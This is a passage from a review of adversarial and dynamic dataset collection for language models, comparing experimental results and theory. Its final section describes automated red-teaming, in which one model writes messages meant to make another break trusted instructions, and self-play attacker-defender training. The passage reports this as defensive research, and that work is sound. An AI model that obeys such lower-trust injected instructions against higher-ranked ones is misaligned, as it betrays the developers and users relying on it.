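These two figures probably overstate the artifacts in both datasets. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't identify the photo behind an SNLI sentence such as "The pets are sitting on a couch", but it can often identify the paragraph here, because there are only ten, each with hundreds of hypotheses. After enough training examples about the ferry, it could learn that statements about its 40 passengers are usually true without ever seeing the paragraph. Its accuracy would then come partly from learned facts about the paragraphs rather than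 from artifacts of how people wrote the data. The difference between 75.4% and 69.7% might therefore partly reflect the greater variety of the dynamic hypotheses, which would make such facts harder to learn, and not only a smaller number of giveaway words.

A more serious gap in the explanation is that difficulty, variety and artifacts all changed together. The model trained on the dynamic data did better, but no experiment in the study changes one property while holding the others fixed. The entire gain might come from greater variety, fewer artifacts, or some property that nobody measured, such as which facts in the paragraphs the workers chose to write about. If variety explains the gain, a researcher could ask workers for varied sentences, or reject repetitive ones, without needing a model in the loop.

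In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) give an example of an experiment that isolates one property. One of their two test cases was the equivalence of sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". They turned real sentences into templates and had crowd workers fill in the blanks. This produced tens of thousands of examples whose vocabulary and grammatical complexity they could vary separately. A BERT model had to train on a relatively large variety of complex sentences before it could apply the rule to complex sentences in general. In the other test case, which involved phrases like "more than 7 years", the model failed to apply what it had learned to different ranges of numbers.

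Their results make it plausible that syntactic variety helped Wallace's dynamic arm, but template sentences about cakes are very different from hypotheses that people invented to beat a model. A more direct check would be to draw samples from the standard and dynamic data with matching vocabulary and sentence structure, train a model on each, and see how much of the 5.5-point difference remains.

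### Whether more rounds would have helped

The study stops at 20 rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, who knew of no longer experiment, asked what could happen in principle if such a process continued. In their model, D is the full range of cases that matter and Dₜ is the data available at round t. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a classifier hₜ on Dₜ.
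2. Find the cases in D that hₜ gets wrong.
3. Mix these with the starting data and all the errors from earlier rounds to form Dₜ₊₁.

After the last round, the classifiers from all the rounds vote on each case.

If training always produced a classifier with no errors on its data, three rounds would be enough for an error-free majority vote. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong on any case, and the other two would outvote it. Real training leaves some share of errors, ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that three rounds then reduce the vote's error to the order of ε² when the starting data is close enough to D. They also prove that further rounds may not help, because for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are settings where the error never falls below ε²/8. This is due to forgetting, since as errors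 accumulate in the mixture, each new classifier can make its share of mistakes on cases that earlier ones got right.

This seems to clash with Wallace's result, where dynamic collection took the lead only after round four, probably because the theory's annotators are far better than real ones. In the theory, each round reveals every kind of mistake the model makes, whereas 550 hypotheses reveal only a few, so twenty real rounds may correspond to only a few ideal ones. The theoretical error floor, ε²/8, is also far below the 15.6% at which the dynamic arm finished. It is 0.5% when ε is 20%, about the error rate of Wallace's standard model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that round 20 had exhausted the method.

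Shirali and colleagues got slightly more discouraging results when they simulated the process on SNLI and on a set of small photographs, giving more weight to the examples the latest model got wrong. The error stayed above zero however long they continued, even though a perfect score was possible. They also cite Wallace's study as evidence that adversarial data does not necessarily improve performance, but that description fits the study's first four rounds much better than its last.

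Their result about wrong labels is more relevant to running such a project. If a share δ of the cases have random labels, and δ is larger than ε, no model can learn those labels. Annotators looking for errors will therefore keep finding these cases, and after enough rounds a substantial fraction of the dataset is noise. An ordinary dataset with the same share of bad labels would not get worse in this way. A project therefore depends more on its checkers the more rounds it runs. In Wallace's dynamic arm, 37% of what the workers wrote never reached the training data.

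## Whether the gains carry over to other models, texts and tasks

The expert test on which the dynamic data led to 26% fewer errors used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. It therefore measured one kind of robustness, accuracy on difficult new statements about familiar texts. For example, a model trained on hundreds of statements about a ferry may do well on a hard new statement about the same ferry. Another kind of robustness is accuracy under distribution shift, when the data are unlike the training data, such as a news report about trams. People who pay for training data usually want this second kind, since they rarely know in advance which texts their model will be used on.

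### A different model and different texts

Workers in the dynamic arm wrote against RoBERTa, so their examples might have helped only RoBERTa. To check, Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the final data from each arm. Before this training, ALBERT scored 69.1% on the expert test. It reached 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the static adversarial data and 85.8% with the dynamic data.

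The training sets rank in the same order for ALBERT as for RoBERTa, but dynamic data has a smaller advantage. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with standard data. Dynamic data improved its score by 16.7 points and standard data improved it by 14.0, so most of the gain came from training on any examples about these paragraphs.

Chance is also harder to exclude for ALBERT. For RoBERTa, McNemar's test gave a significant result however much the two models' errors overlapped. For ALBERT, the test statistic could be as low as about 2.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance. The two versions of ALBERT made roughly 165 and 139 errors, and the difference is significant if they missed at least 62 of the same questions. That is plausible, because both versions tend to miss hard questions, but Wallace and colleagues give no such test for ALBERT. A test of 979 examples is also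 too small to show whether the 1.2-point gap between the dynamic and static data is due to chance. Bowman and Dahl estimate in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples.

Wallace and colleagues tested their final RoBERTa models under distribution shift on two existing NLI tests, HANS and the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI. HANS checks whether a model assumes that a hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "The pilot thanked the nurse". The mismatched part of MultiNLI uses texts from kinds of sources absent from MultiNLI's training data. On these tests, the models from all three arms had about the same accuracy as the model they had started from.

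The HANS result is more surprising, because HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap, and the dynamic data had weakened that clue. In the standard data, 41.5% of all hypotheses were entailed, compared with 54.2% of those that shared more than 90% of their words with the paragraph. In the dynamic data the figures were 45.4% and 47.3%, so word overlap hardly helped to guess the label. The model may have learned to rely on overlap earlier, and weakening the clue in the new examples evidently did not undo that.

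Still, this is weak evidence against dynamic collection in general. The starting model had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and a third large dataset, so some 7,000 examples about ten paragraphs are a small addition. The result shows no general improvement from this amount of data, and no sign that 20 rounds of adversarial examples damaged what the model had already learned. Since Wallace and colleagues released their data, an easy further check would be to train on nine of the paragraphs and test on the tenth.

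### A randomised study of question writing

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested distribution shift much more broadly in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned people to three groups to write questions. One group tried to fool the pretrained model BERT, another tried to fool a different one, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. Without random assignment, the people who chose to write against a model might be unusually inventive, and their data would then differ for that reason rather than because of the model.

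All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, which were the openings of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a writer wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. Writers earned 75 cents per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

The researchers then built matched datasets. Suppose two of the five questions written against BERT for some passage had fooled it. The researchers put those two in one dataset, two drawn at random from the same five in another, and two drawn at random from the five standard questions in a third. The three datasets therefore had the same number of questions on every passage, and each dataset had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers built three more datasets in the same way for ELECTRA.

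Adversarial training data usually helped on adversarial tests from earlier work, though ELECTRA gained nothing from questions written to fool it. On 12 outside datasets, standard training data was mostly better. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 when trained on standard data than when trained on questions written to fool it, and the gap was more than ten percentage points on six.

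The results for RoBERTa, a model none of the writers had worked against, show where the loss comes from. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the correct answer after training on each of the three BERT datasets.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions written against BERT | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
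| DROP (arithmetic over paragraphs) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions (source of the passages) | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical texts) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

RoBERTa scored an average of 5.9 points lower when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on standard questions. Adding the questions that BERT had answered correctly closed 4.6 points of that gap. Most of the harm therefore came from discarding people's failed attempts to fool BERT, rather than from asking them to try.

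The same thing happened when the researchers added the new questions to an existing set of 23,100. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets after training on the existing set alone. Adding standard questions raised the average to 47.7 and adding random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0, but adding only those that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2.

One reason may be that the writers stopped asking questions BERT could already answer. Among the 1,130 standard questions that the researchers held out, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 for the random adversarial questions and 50 for those that had fooled BERT. Questions about numbers rose from 7 in a sample of 100 standard questions to 18 in a sample of 100 random adversarial ones. This probably helps explain the unusual result on DROP, whose arithmetic questions also came from writers working against a model.

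### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kaushik's writers faced a fixed model in a single round, while writers in Wallace's dynamic condition faced one that kept improving over 20 rounds. Kaushik's group studied question answering, with about three training questions on each of thousands of passages. Wallace's group studied NLI, with nearly 700 usable hypotheses on each of ten paragraphs, and ran its main test on those same paragraphs.

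The two studies' results are compatible where they overlap. Standard data was also better in Wallace's first four rounds, and neither study found a general benefit on new kinds of text. On Natural Questions, the outside dataset closest to Kaushik's passages, training on random adversarial questions worked as well as training on standard ones. Wallace's datasets also kept every hypothesis whose label the checkers confirmed, even those that had not fooled the model, so they resemble Kaushik's random adversarial dataset more than the harmful one.

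After reading Kaushik's results, Wallace and colleagues predicted that many rounds would produce gains on tests written without a model. They were right about tests on the same paragraphs. For new texts, no experiment has separated the effect of the number of rounds from the effects of the task and the range of texts. Such an experiment would need many rounds of collection over many texts, a standard arm for comparison, and a test on texts from other sources.

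Wallace's study design also limits how much we can conclude from its positive result. The ten paragraphs all came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and the team chose them partly because they invited many different hypotheses. The researchers trained each final model with five random seeds to reduce the effect of chance in training, but they collected each arm's data only once. They also wrote 680 of the 1,000 original test examples themselves. Repeating the study with new paragraphs, new workers and a test written only by outsiders would address all of these doubts.

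### Lost coverage, unstable rankings and stalled progress

The missing "when" questions are an example of the lost coverage that Bowman and Dahl had warned about. Such a gap also skews benchmark comparisons, because if a test contains only questions that one model got wrong, a new model can outscore that model by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer overall.

The danger is smaller for training data, because a model can learn the missing skills from other examples. Wallace's models had already trained on three ordinary datasets. His dynamic data was also more varied than an equally large sample of the standard data, with about 25,600 distinct word pairs compared with 23,300. Its wording was therefore not narrow, though a dataset with varied wording can still omit a skill. Kaushik's results suggest that keeping the questions the model got right is a simple precaution.

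Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how adversarial selection affects comparisons between models. They used 18 models in turn to filter easy examples out of four existing test sets. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually dropped several places when a copy of itself was the filter. People often disagreed about the labels of the remaining examples.

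Most of this evidence comes from automatic filtering, and Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about human-written examples. They found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI that workers had written against it, while most other models scored around chance. This is a good reason not to judge models on a test that targets one of them. It does not undermine Wallace's main result, because experts wrote the test for that result with no model in the loop, and checkers had removed training examples with disputed labels.

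The theory of Shirali and colleagues raises a different doubt. The ε² error that they proved for three rounds depends on starting data close to the full range of cases that matter. Without that condition, their bound is of the order of

ε² + ε · d

where ε is again each classifier's share of errors on its own training data, and d measures how far the starting data is from that full range. More exactly, it is the largest possible difference between how often two classifiers disagree on the starting data and how often they disagree on the full range. If ε is 10% and d is 0.5, the first term is 1% and the second is 5%. Distribution shift can therefore use up most of the benefit that the extra rounds would otherwise bring.

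The theorem also assumes that annotators can find model errors across the full range of inputs. Wallace's workers could find model errors only on statements about ten paragraphs, so the theorem covers further statements about those paragraphs but not statements about other texts.

Shirali and colleagues offer a way past the ε² level at which progress can stall. An organiser would run three rounds, combine the three classifiers by a vote, and use the errors of that vote to start another three rounds, until there are three such groups. A final vote among the groups reduces the error to the order of ε³ if the starting data is close enough to the full range. But this takes nine rounds and careful coordination, and the error can still stall at ε³/2.

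### When a program writes the examples

Language models can now replace the writers, as Llama did in Kazoom's study. The main example concerns an idea Wallace helped introduce at OpenAI in a 2024 paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The hierarchy ranks the sources of a chatbot's instructions from most to least trusted: the chatbot's maker, the developer of an app, the user, and web pages or other tools. The chatbot should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

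Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow trusted instructions more reliably when less trusted messages conflict with them. Wallace is not an author, though they thank him for feedback. Each training task begins with a simple trusted instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no". A second language model then writes a less trusted message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. It tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them based on the results. A short program checks GPT-5-Mini's final answers, and training rewards the ones that obey the trusted instruction.

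This is close to dynamic adversarial collection, with a model in place of the writers and a program in place of the checkers. The writing model never changes, but its messages get harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. The program also reduces labeling errors, which Shirali and colleagues showed can pile up over the rounds. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out tasks where reasonable people might disagree about the right answer.

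Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, or about 63% fewer failures. Some of these benchmarks closely resemble the training tasks, so results on the less similar ones are better evidence of whether the gains carry over. On five internal tests with different kinds of tasks, the average rose from 89.2% to 94.8%. Most of that gain came from two tests of conflicts between users and higher-ranked sources, and scores did not improve on conflicts between the maker and the developer. Paid human attackers, who could adapt to the model, succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it.

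These results are better evidence of transfer than anything in Wallace's study, but most of the tests are still adversarial, and Kaushik's study had already found that adversarial data helps on adversarial tests. Such tests are a sensible measure for a chatbot that strangers will attack. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary conversations, although OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), reports this under the heading "No capability regressions". Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

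The experiment also can't show how much continually generating new attacks contributed. When Guo and colleagues removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed, they removed only types of task. They didn't train a version of GPT-5-Mini on the same tasks with a fixed set of attacks, which would have been the equivalent of Wallace's static arm. The gain might come mostly from practising on conflicting instructions of any kind.

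Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this sort in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They trained a single model both to write attacks and to defend against them, and compared it with a model trained to defend against a fixed set. The model that faced new attacks was substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks, though part of its advantage may come from learning to write attacks, which the other model never did. Attacks written against an improving defender were also 17.8% more diverse than attacks written against a frozen one, much as Wallace's dynamic hypotheses were more varied than his static ones.

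That variety is not guaranteed. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a different learning method to train an attacker and a defender together. They found that the attacks tended to become more alike, which may limit how well the defender handles unfamiliar ones.
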